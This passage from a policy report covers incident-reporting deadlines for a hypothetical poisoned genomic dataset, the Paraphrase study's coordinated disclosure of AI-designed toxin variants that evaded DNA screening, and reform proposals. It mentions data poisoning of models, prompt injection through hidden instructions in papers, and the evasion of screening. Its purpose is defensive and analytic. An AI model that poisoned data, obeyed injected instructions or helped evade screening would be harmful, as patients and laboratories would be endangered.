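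State breach laws may also apply. Their deadlines vary, and some are shorter than HIPAA's.

### Days 9 to 56: the altered dataset

On day 9, a Wednesday, the host compares the shared dataset with a backup and finds the false labels. It warns the university on Thursday, and the university warns the hospital and the manufacturer on Friday, day 11. The host and the university act quickly, but none of the laws in this case sets a deadline for either of them.

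Under CLIA, if the hospital's laboratory finds that it has reported a wrong result, it must promptly tell whoever ordered the test and issue a corrected report. But the duty starts when the laboratory detects an error, so it first has to decide how many old results to recheck. The laboratory probably does not have to tell the FDA, because it designed the test itself and the university never sold the model as a medical device.

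The manufacturer stops production while it rechecks its cells. NIS2 requires companies to report significant incidents, including those that could cause severe disruption, serious financial loss or considerable damage to others. If the manufacturer decides on Friday that the stoppage qualifies, it owes the German authorities an early warning by Saturday, a fuller notification by Monday and a final report within a month of that notification. Reporting is the safer choice even if nobody broke into the company's own network, because NIS2's definition of an incident includes an event that compromises the integrity of data a system processes.

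On Tuesday, day 15, the managers conclude that the lost production is material to investors. The manufacturer then has four business days to file a Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so the deadline is Monday, day 21, if there are no public holidays. The four days run from that decision, not from the discovery, but a company must not delay the decision unreasonably. Amgen's four days started almost four weeks after it learned of its intrusion. The commission's definition of an incident covers systems that a company uses but does not own, so it could include a model run by a university. The host has no public shareholders, so it files nothing with the commission.

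Other duties depend on whether any medicine has left the factory. If the false results mean that doses sold in the United States might be unsafe or ineffective, the drug company must send the FDA a biological product deviation report within 45 days of learning of the problem. If it heard on day 11, the report is due by day 56. The drug company must report because it holds the licence, but it depends on the manufacturer for information. If every dose is still at the factory, GMP requires an investigation but the deviation rule doesn't require a report. European medicines regulators also expect prompt notice of a defect that could lead to a recall.

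If the stoppage is likely to disrupt the US supply of a life-supporting therapy, the drug company could also have to report it to the FDA. The report would be due as soon as practicable, and no later than five business days after the interruption began.

### Deadlines that would apply to different facts

Several other reporting rules would not apply to this case but could apply to a similar one.

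| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Why it does not apply here |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or a malfunction could do so if it happened again | Maker: 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed. Hospital: 10 working days for a death or serious injury | Nobody sold the model as a medical device |
| FDA correction and removal reports | A maker repairs or withdraws a device to reduce a health risk | 10 working days after starting | The same |
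| Select agent rules | Theft, loss or release of a listed organism or toxin | Immediately, with a written form within 7 days | The intruder took only data |
| California's AI law | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The model is far too small |
| New York's AI law, from January 2027 | A similar incident | 72 hours | The same |
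| NIH's data-access terms | A security breach involving controlled-access data | 24 hours | The dataset did not come from NIH |
| GDPR | Theft, loss or alteration of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours to the regulator; people at high risk without undue delay | A US company held US patients' records |

### What nobody has to report

The false labels could hurt more people than the theft, but the alteration alone gives neither the host nor the university a duty to report. HIPAA's breach rule covers access to identifiable health information or its disclosure, and the shared dataset contains none. The GDPR treats alteration as a breach only if the data is personal. The university suffered no intrusion, since it downloaded a file normally and trained a model on it.

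CIRCIA's final rule might not change this. The 2024 proposal focuses on harm to an organisation's own systems, such as a substantial loss of integrity or unauthorized access through a supplier. The break-in at the host could meet that test, but the university could reasonably say that its computers had worked correctly throughout and only the data was wrong.

Every report about the false labels results from something they caused: a wrong test result, a stopped factory or a doubtful batch. If the hospital and the manufacturer had only been testing the model, probably nobody would have had to tell any authority about the labels. Most of the deadlines also start when someone becomes aware of a problem, so they might never start if a poisoned model passes its usual tests.

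Suppose 300 other research groups also downloaded the altered dataset. No general US law obliges the host to warn them, though its data-use agreement might. Anyone harmed could sue a host that kept offering data it knew to be false, but only after the damage was done. Some European users might have better protection, because a host that was a cloud provider covered by NIS2 would have to tell its customers about a significant incident likely to affect its service.

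The university is in a similar position. If it has published its model's weights, it has no general duty to tell the people who downloaded them. Some recipients may also have copied the data into other databases, as happened with the misclassified *Gemmiger* entry.

The host should warn all 300 groups anyway, and it can do so only if it has kept a list of who downloaded which version. A useful warning would include:

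- the affected versions and the dates when they were available
- the records that the intruder changed, if the host knows them
- the hash of the last version that the host trusts, and where to get it
- a contact for users who have already trained a model on the data.

The host can send the same warning to BIO-ISAC, which could reach laboratories that received the dataset from someone else. The host should first ask its lawyers whether the 2015 law on sharing information about attacks still protects it. In early November, associations of infrastructure operators were asking Congress to renew that law for another ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). If the legal protection is uncertain, the host should word the warning carefully but still send it, because the dataset affects medical tests.

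Users can protect themselves better through contracts. Many contracts require a supplier to report a breach of personal data. The hospital and the manufacturer should also require a supplier to notify them within a day or two of learning that someone has altered a dataset or model they rely on.

### The Paraphrase study

Someone who finds a flaw before an attacker uses it has a different problem, because a public warning helps defenders but may also teach attackers. Software researchers usually use coordinated disclosure, which means they tell whoever can fix the flaw before telling the public. The best-documented example in biology is the Microsoft-led Paraphrase study, which found a weakness in the software that DNA makers use for synthesis screening.

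In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used AI tools to design thousands of variants of the toxin ricin and found that screening software did not flag them. The team did not physically make the variants.

Horvitz and Wittmann first approached the leaders of two DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. The companies tested the variants against their screening systems and confirmed the problem. Horvitz says in a Microsoft Research podcast that the team then quietly shared its paper with a few trusted contacts, including some in government.

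Next the team brought in RTX BBN Technologies, Battelle, Aclid and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, to help repair the software. In deciding who could safely know, it reasoned that anyone with the skills and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included. Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's security staff, and the team modelled its response on a computer emergency response team (CERT), a group that coordinates the repair of software flaws.

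The makers of the screening tools developed patches, which the team shared with organisations around the world before publishing the full study in *Science* in October 2025. A preprint had appeared in December 2024. Discovery to journal publication took about two years.

All the screening systems tested had missed some AI-designed variants. Khan and Thorat (2026) report in *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* that the patch raised detection to 97 percent. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't mean that 3 percent of dangerous orders now get through, because the test used computer designs, many of which might not work as toxins. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools it tested may not be able to make proteins that both work and escape the patched software.

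The same team tested the patched tools again under harder conditions. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) report that two of the four tools performed robustly without further changes and that the other two improved after upgrades. They expect the current screening approach to become less effective as design tools improve. DNA makers will therefore need to update their screening tools regularly, much as people update antivirus software.

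A patch also protects only the companies that install it. No public record appears to show which DNA makers have done so, and the patch doesn't help if a company screens no orders. A laboratory choosing a supplier can at least ask which screening tool the company uses and when it last updated the tool.

### Withholding the sensitive details

The team wanted to publish its findings without giving readers instructions for evading screening. *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The objection was reasonable, since researchers cannot check a result if they cannot repeat the experiment, but a complete description might have helped someone evade screening.

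The solution was tiered access, which *Science* had not used before. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the published article contains the main findings, while IBBIS controls access to the sensitive data and methods. Reviewers decide how much to share with each applicant. Someone will have to answer requests for years after the original project ends, and Horvitz arranged an endowment to support the work. Wittmann and colleagues used IBBIS again in 2026 to withhold the data from their second study.

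Tiered access slows independent checking and lets a small group decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. It also cannot stop a capable person from repeating the experiment with public tools. It is still better than the simpler choices of publishing everything or asking readers to trust a result that nobody outside the team can examine.

### The SBRC's plan for a standing process

Horvitz could reach the chief executives of DNA companies and ask Microsoft's security chief for advice. A graduate student who found a similar flaw might not know whom to call. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC), which IBBIS hosts, wants to make reporting such flaws less dependent on personal contacts.

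The SBRC's main job is to agree on which DNA sequences screening software should flag. Its funding appeal, *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium*, says the consortium has more than 30 member organisations and has classified over 1.1 million sequences. The members include the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and all the major providers of screening tools, so one message to the SBRC could reach most of the people who would have to fix a flaw.

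The consortium's members have taken part in several coordinated responses, including the Paraphrase study and a later one led by Ben-Gurion University. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi write in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that the consortium has developed data-sharing agreements based on standard cybersecurity practice. It is now working to set up a permanent group that would connect researchers who find flaws with the people who maintain the tools.

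That group does not exist yet, and the SBRC has money only until the end of 2026, according to its funding appeal. It seeks between $162,500 and $539,800 for another year and expects to slow its work if it receives nothing. It is also a voluntary consortium that relies on experts with limited time. Applicants for funding tend to emphasize their own importance, but the sums are small compared with the cost of a federal programme, and no other body appears ready to take over this role.

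### Comparison with software flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can use a much more established system.

| | Ordinary software | DNA screening software |
|---|---|---|
| Record of a flaw | A public CVE number, which identifies the same flaw everywhere | No comparable public list |
| Coordinator | The software's maker, or CISA or the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University if several companies are affected | The SBRC, informally, while it sets up a permanent group |
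| Time before publication | Often 45 to 90 days, even if no fix is ready | No standard period; about two years for the Paraphrase study |
| How a customer checks for a fix | Compare the installed version with the public notice | Ask the supplier |

The two flaws in Illumina's sequencers each had a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, so a hospital, the FDA and CISA could be sure they were discussing the same flaw.

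Biology cannot copy this system unchanged. A typical software flaw is a mistake in one product, which its maker can correct. Alexanian and colleagues point out that flaws in DNA screening tend to affect several tools at once, because the tools rely on the same public data and understanding of biology. One company may therefore be unable to fix the problem alone, and its fix could reveal the weakness in its competitors' tools. A 90-day deadline could also be dangerous if the fix required new biological research. But without a deadline, a company can postpone the fix indefinitely. The SBRC could set a default period and allow extensions when the company explains what remains to be done.

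Khan and Thorat recommend adapting CERT-style disclosure for DNA makers, but note that companies might resist because customers expect their sequences to remain confidential, and because a company that admits a weakness may lose business or face legal trouble. The SBRC's data-sharing agreements may ease the concern about confidentiality. A public list could ease the concern about admitting weaknesses if it eventually included flaws in many companies' tools, since no single company would then stand out.

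Even a well-funded SBRC would deal only with screening, so it would not be the obvious contact for someone who found false labels in a genomic dataset or a hidden fault in a protein model. An ordinary disclosure policy may not help either. The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2025), for example, invites reports about systems that the German institute owns or controls. That limit is sensible for the institute, but it excludes a public database that its scientists only download.

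In the invented case, an outside researcher who spotted the false labels before the host did should contact the host first, then the university if its model was already in use. If neither replied, BIO-ISAC would be a reasonable next step. CISA could help if the cause was a software flaw, but it has no particular expertise in judging whether a genetic change is harmful. A dataset's owner can make reporting much easier by publishing an address for reports of suspicious data and naming someone to answer them.

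## Proposals to close the gaps

In the hypothetical break-in, no general US law required the host to warn people who had downloaded its altered dataset. Several groups have proposed reforms that might fill gaps like this one, although most had misuse in mind. The table compares the main proposals, and its last column is a judgement about who would bear most of the cost.

| Proposal | Gap it would close | Who would have new duties | Who would enforce them | Who would bear most of the cost |
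|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover biotechnology within the existing sectors | No clear lead agency | CISA | Congress, by reviewing CISA's reports | CISA |
| Create a biotechnology sector | The same | A new sector lead | The White House and Congress | The new lead, and companies that have to deal with two leads |
| Give one federal body the lead on biosecurity | Several agencies share responsibility | A coordinating office | The White House and Congress | The federal government |
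| Require audits and security standards | No rule protects most model weights | Model developers | Licensed auditors, backed by a federal agency | Developers |
| Rely on liability | Nobody pays for the harm | Developers and others who were careless | Courts | Developers, insurers and the injured people who have to sue |
| Assign duties by control point | Each organisation assumes another is responsible | Whoever controls each step | Regulators, not yet named | Every organisation in the chain |
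| Strengthen biosafety and add layers of defence | Some laboratories fall outside existing safety programmes | Laboratories and their suppliers | Funders, insurers and model providers | Small laboratories |

### Covering biotechnology within the existing sectors

The Protecting Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure Act (H.R. 10569 and S. 5502) is one of two bills introduced on 24 September 2026 that would carry out a recommendation of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) to protect biotechnology through the existing critical infrastructure sectors. According to *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (Bergeson, 2026), the act would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 45 days to produce a work plan. Under the plan, DHS would identify the companies and information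 sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) involved, tell companies if an existing sector covers them, and get them represented on the councils where each industry meets the government.

The other bill, the Protecting Biological Data Act, would treat computer systems that handle genomic sequences as critical infrastructure. Starks reports that CISA would gain staff for this work and run joint exercises with companies.

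Ro Khanna, a California congressman who sits on the commission, offered versions of both proposals as amendments to the annual defence bill in June. The September wording may differ, but the amendments show how the duties could work. Khanna's infrastructure amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have CISA assign staff to help biotechnology infrastructure that has no sector lead, consult BIO-ISAC and Health-ISAC when assessing risks, and report to Congress on its progress within a year of submitting the plan. Khanna's amendment on biological data (2026), which has the same title, would also require CISA to provide a secure line for reporting incidents and asking for help. The host in the invented case could have used that line to report the false labels, but would not have been required to.

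All these duties fall on the government. Companies would have someone to contact but no new obligations. The infrastructure amendment requires CISA to "take such actions as may be necessary" to protect biotechnology, but it does not let the agency order a company to secure its model or fine one that refuses.

It is also unclear which organisations the extra staff would serve. A vaccine maker already has HHS as its lead agency, and a start-up that trains models probably counts as a software company, for which CISA is already the lead. CISA would have to decide which organisations have no lead. The data amendment covers "genomic sequences and other sensitive biometric data", which clearly includes genomes held by a hospital but might not include an enzyme database or the weights of a protein model.

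Neither amendment provides money. The data amendment requires CISA, which is still rebuilding after cuts, to have "sufficient staff" for the work. The June timetable has also slipped. It called for a plan to update the national infrastructure strategy by 30 September 2026, and the sponsors introduced the bills six days before that deadline.

On 21 October, Bergeson described both bills only as introduced. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The proposals could also become law as part of the defence bill. NSCEB (2026) reported in July that the armed services committees of both chambers had included several biotechnology provisions in their versions. But the sponsors introduced separate bills in September, which suggests that these two proposals were not yet among those provisions.

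### A separate biotechnology sector

The commission chose not to add a seventeenth sector because the existing ones already cover some biotechnology infrastructure. A new sector would overlap with them, so a vaccine maker might have to deal with a biotechnology lead as well as HHS. Other industries also want their own sectors. Starks mentions lobbying for space and artificial intelligence, and a president who agreed to one request would find it harder to refuse the rest.

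The best argument for a new sector is that it would help organisations that do not fit well into the existing sectors, such as a company that designs enzymes for several industries. They would have one agency to call, and its staff could learn to recognise a poisoned database or a sabotaged bioreactor. But the agencies that lead sectors mostly give advice, so a new sector would not by itself require anyone to protect a model's weights.

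The commission left open the option of creating a new sector. It wants DHS to check, within two years of updating the national plan, whether any critical area of biotechnology still falls outside the existing sectors. This order is sensible because the government would learn which organisations are not covered before creating a sector for them.

### One body to lead on biosecurity

A sector lead deals with the security of one industry, but some reformers want a body with authority across the whole government. The National Biotechnology Initiative Act (H.R. 2756 and S. 1387) was introduced on 9 April 2025, according to National Law Review's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act Would Implement Recommendations*. It would create a national biotechnology coordination office. Each participating agency would name an official of assistant secretary rank to lead its biotechnology work and sit on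 a joint committee.

The proposed office would give CISA and the FDA an obvious place to settle who handles a tampered genetic test. However, NSCEB's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act 2025* (2025) lists biosecurity and biosafety alongside the office's other jobs, which include getting products to market and streamlining regulation. Officials whose success depends on faster approvals may be slow to support a security rule that delays them. The office would coordinate other agencies' work, and those agencies would presumably remain responsible for inspections and fines.

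The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* instead recommends a dedicated biosecurity team in HHS to coordinate across government and a separate federal office to oversee biological data. Under the September data bill, CISA would also have a leading role in protecting genomic data. If Congress adopted all of these proposals, a genome company could have four coordinators and not know which had the final say. Congress would have to choose one and give it final authority in law.

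Some experts doubt that authority should be concentrated at all. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* collects proposals for overlapping authorities, on the grounds that local controls can keep working when national oversight fails. A university biosafety committee, for example, might catch something that a federal office missed. But overlap only helps if each body knows what it must check. A lead body could assign those responsibilities without taking over the other bodies' inspections.

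### Audits and security standards for models

Coordinators would not fill the gap for organisations that only train models, because most have no security duties to coordinate. A second Belfer paper, *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, proposes a regulated market in auditing. The government would define the safety results it wants, and NIST or its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would write the technical standards. Private auditors licensed by the government would then check the developers.

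For example, the government might require that no single employee can copy a model's weights. The standard would specify what evidence is needed, and the auditor would try to make a copy using one employee's account. The government would not need to hire a large staff of specialists, whom AI companies can usually pay more. But as in financial auditing, if developers choose and pay their auditors, a lenient auditor will get more business, so some agency must be able to check the auditors' work and withdraw their licences.

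The audits would also cover only frontier models, which would exclude a university's protein model. *Deterrence by Resilience* proposes broader rules that would cover autonomous laboratories and depend on biological capability as well as computing power. If a model had to exceed the thresholds for both, one the size of Evo 2 could be exempt because it used too little computing power. The rules could cover a small model trained on unusually dangerous data if exceeding either threshold were enough.

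*The Dual-Use Frontier* proposes regulating machines as well, with a federal licence for sensitive laboratory equipment. Buyers would need approval for each purchase, and the government would register owners and track later sales. The licence is mainly a measure against misuse, but officials could also use the register to warn owners, including those who bought second-hand, when someone finds a flaw in a machine. But a small laboratory could wait weeks for permission to buy a routine instrument.

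### Relying on liability

Under liability rules, a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, even without inspectors. Legislators do not have to guess which security measures will still make sense in five years, because a court decides whether the developer's conduct was careless.

This works poorly for the attacks that are hardest to notice. If a poisoned BRCA1 tool gave a patient a falsely reassuring result, she would first have to discover the error. She would then have to trace it to the training data and show that somebody's carelessness had caused it. If the model came from a university that gave it away free, or a start-up that had since closed, there might be nobody to pay her. Theft is easier for courts to handle, but the main victim is usually the developer, which already has reason to protect its property.

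*Deterrence by Resilience* proposes combining liability with regulation. Developers that arranged independent audits and tested their models rigorously could receive tax credits, preference in government purchasing and a liability safe harbour, which protects a company from some lawsuits if it followed agreed practices. If those practices are out of date, the company is still protected and an injured patient gets no compensation. NIST's guidance on securing AI is still mostly in draft, so Congress would have few finished practices to name in a safe harbour law.

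### Assigning duties by control point

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* identifies the points where someone could stop a harmful event and assigns responsibility for each to whoever controls it. The first three columns of the table below summarise this scheme. The last column is a judgement about attacks, because the review mostly concerns misuse.

| Who | Proposed duty | Gap the review identifies | Value against an attack |
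|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Test models before release, secure fine-tuning and limit access by risk | No standard thresholds for dangerous capability | High if the duty includes guarding weights and training data |
| Cloud providers | Enforce access limits and watch for misuse | Inconsistent checks on customers | Could reveal a stolen account |
| DNA makers | Check customers and sequences, and compare related orders | Split or AI-redesigned orders get through | Low for an order changed to another harmless sequence |
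| Makers of benchtop synthesisers | Build in screening that users cannot tamper with | Machines bypass the suppliers' screening | Limits what an intruder could make |
| Laboratories | Require human approval at critical steps and keep logs nobody can alter | Weak controls on autonomous systems | Could stop a corrupted instruction, or at least record it |
| Funders | Make grants conditional on a security review | Uneven enforcement | Depends on what the review covers |
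| Regulators | Set minimum standards, verify them and collect incident reports | No binding checks on DNA synthesis or access to models | Could make the other duties enforceable |
| Public-health agencies | Watch for outbreaks and respond | Too few resources | Might notice a sabotaged test when case numbers look odd |

This approach suits AI agents particularly well. An attacker can hide instructions in a research paper or database entry, and an agent that reads them may carry them out. The laboratory can guard against this by giving the agent as few permissions as possible and requiring a person to approve any step that could cause harm, whereas whoever wrote the paper or made the robot can do little.

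The scheme leaves out the people who maintain public databases, even though the review calls for reliable records of where training data came from. The review cites an experiment in which medical text models gave more harmful answers after 0.001 percent of their training text was replaced with misinformation. Developers can check the data they download, but only a database's maintainers can correct an entry for everyone who uses it. The scheme also has no separate rows for hospitals or medicine factories, and "regulators" could mean any of half a dozen agencies. The entry on binding checks is partly out of date, because the November screening policy requires NIST to verify the screeners that serve federally funded laboratories.

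The burden would depend on how many roles an organisation has. A university group that trains a model, runs a robot and hosts the resulting dataset would have several sets of duties and perhaps one part-time administrator to manage them. Congress could reduce this burden by making the university responsible rather than the research group, as NIH already does for controlled genomic data.

### Biosafety first

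*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that governments have concentrated on deliberate misuse and neglected accidents. AI is likely to bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and staff at poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. GovAI calls them "gray zone" actors, meaning people whose intentions are harmless or unclear but who work at the edge of the normal safety system.

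It recommends four immediate steps:

- require evidence of good biosafety before giving anyone access to the riskiest biological models
- create a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI in biology
- have insurers, funders and investors check a laboratory's biosafety
- write containment standards for self-driving laboratories, including conditions under which an experiment must stop.

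Two of these proposals would help against sabotage, though none is a cybersecurity measure. A robot that stops when a temperature leaves its safe range will stop whether a typing error or an intruder caused the change, provided the intruder cannot alter the limit. The register could reveal attacks that looked like accidents, for instance if several laboratories reported the same odd failure after downloading the same protocol.

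Insurers and investors could influence start-ups that take no federal money, but their enforcement would be uneven. An insurer cares about losses it might have to pay for, and a laboratory can sometimes buy a cheaper policy from an insurer that asks fewer questions. The access rule could also shut out the gray-zone laboratories that GovAI wants to bring into the safety system, unless someone helps them qualify.

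### Layers of defence

RAND, another research organisation, prefers several partial barriers to one strong one. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports on RAND's nine strategies, which include limiting access to sensitive information and materials, looking for signs of misuse and preparing public-health agencies well enough to deter an attacker. Steph Guerra, who led the work, is more worried about open tools and data from universities than about drug companies' data, which is already private. She wants "tiered systems of access" for the datasets most susceptible to misuse.

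*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) includes more specific measures, two of which could help against attacks. Safety bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws and give them somewhere to report them. Checking a design's audit logs before anyone makes the DNA could show that someone changed the design after the scientist approved it. The paper also recommends enforcing existing protections for materials and equipment, which needs money and inspectors but no new law.

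A layered plan can leave responsibility vague, because the owner of each layer may rely on the next layer to catch what theirs misses. RAND seems aware of this problem. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop that produced preliminary plans for putting measures into practice, including what each group would have to do. Governments would still have to make those assignments binding.

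### The case against new rules

A sceptic can point out that there is still no publicly confirmed attack on a biological AI model in real use. The evidence on misuse is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a randomized study in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Those with AI models from mid-2025 did not do significantly better than those without. In a different study, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks, but a correct answer on such a task does not mean a novice could make the experiment work.

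New rules would also be hardest on small firms and laboratories, which are least able to follow them. A five-person laboratory can't hire a compliance team as a large drug company can, so it has to use a scientist's time. Elgabry, Nesbeth and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAKE*, a study of the security of ingestible medical devices, that fragmented guidance already leaves start-ups and small firms unsure how to comply. Companies then complete risk assessments as a formality, without changing the design.

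The agencies also lack capacity. CISA has lost staff, and NIST has not finished its guidance. If agencies don't have time to enforce a rule, it mostly burdens honest organisations, because careless ones can ignore it.

The tools that RAND and others want to control also help scientists design vaccines and find drugs. Controls that slow this work would harm people too, even if nobody can identify them. Of the two Belfer papers, *The Dual-Use Frontier* warns that excessive regulation could slow biomedical innovation, and *Deterrence by Resilience* accepts that regulation often brings compliance costs.

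These are good reasons to reject a licence for every model or a long security plan for every laboratory. They are weaker reasons to reject duties that take little work, such as naming a person responsible for a model or warning users that a dataset has false entries. Few attacks may be known partly because of the lack of reporting duties. Congress could require reports first, which would need an agency with enough staff to read them, and use them to decide whether more expensive measures are worthwhile.

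### Disagreements about facts and about priorities

Better evidence could settle some of these arguments. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* finds only moderate agreement among researchers about how close catastrophic misuse is. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes from the controlled trials that AI significantly helps people with modest scientific backgrounds. That need not contradict the study of 153 novices, because the trials may have tested different people, tasks and models. AI has also improved considerably since mid-2025. Repeating the laboratory study with current models and participants with different levels of training would narrow the disagreement.

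*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* identifies two more open factual questions. The first is how much an openly released model adds to what an attacker could already learn from published sequences and search tools. The second is whether anyone can reliably verify what a model can do. The second question matters for audits because, if no test can show that a model is free of hidden faults, auditors should spend less time on the model's answers and more on who had access to the weights and where the data came from.

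Even perfect evidence would not resolve other disagreements. Two people could accept the same estimate of the risk from open viral data and still disagree about how many months of delay to vaccine research would be acceptable to reduce it. GovAI gives weight to accidents, which are frequent and usually minor, while others would spend the same money guarding against a rare attack that could kill millions. More data on either risk would not settle how a government should compare them.

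People also disagree about whose losses the government should prevent. When a thief copies a company's enzyme model, the company loses most, and some people would let it arrange its own security. When someone corrupts a genetic database, patients bear the loss, although they never chose the database and cannot check it. A legislator could therefore oppose security rules for private models but support them for the datasets used in medical tests.
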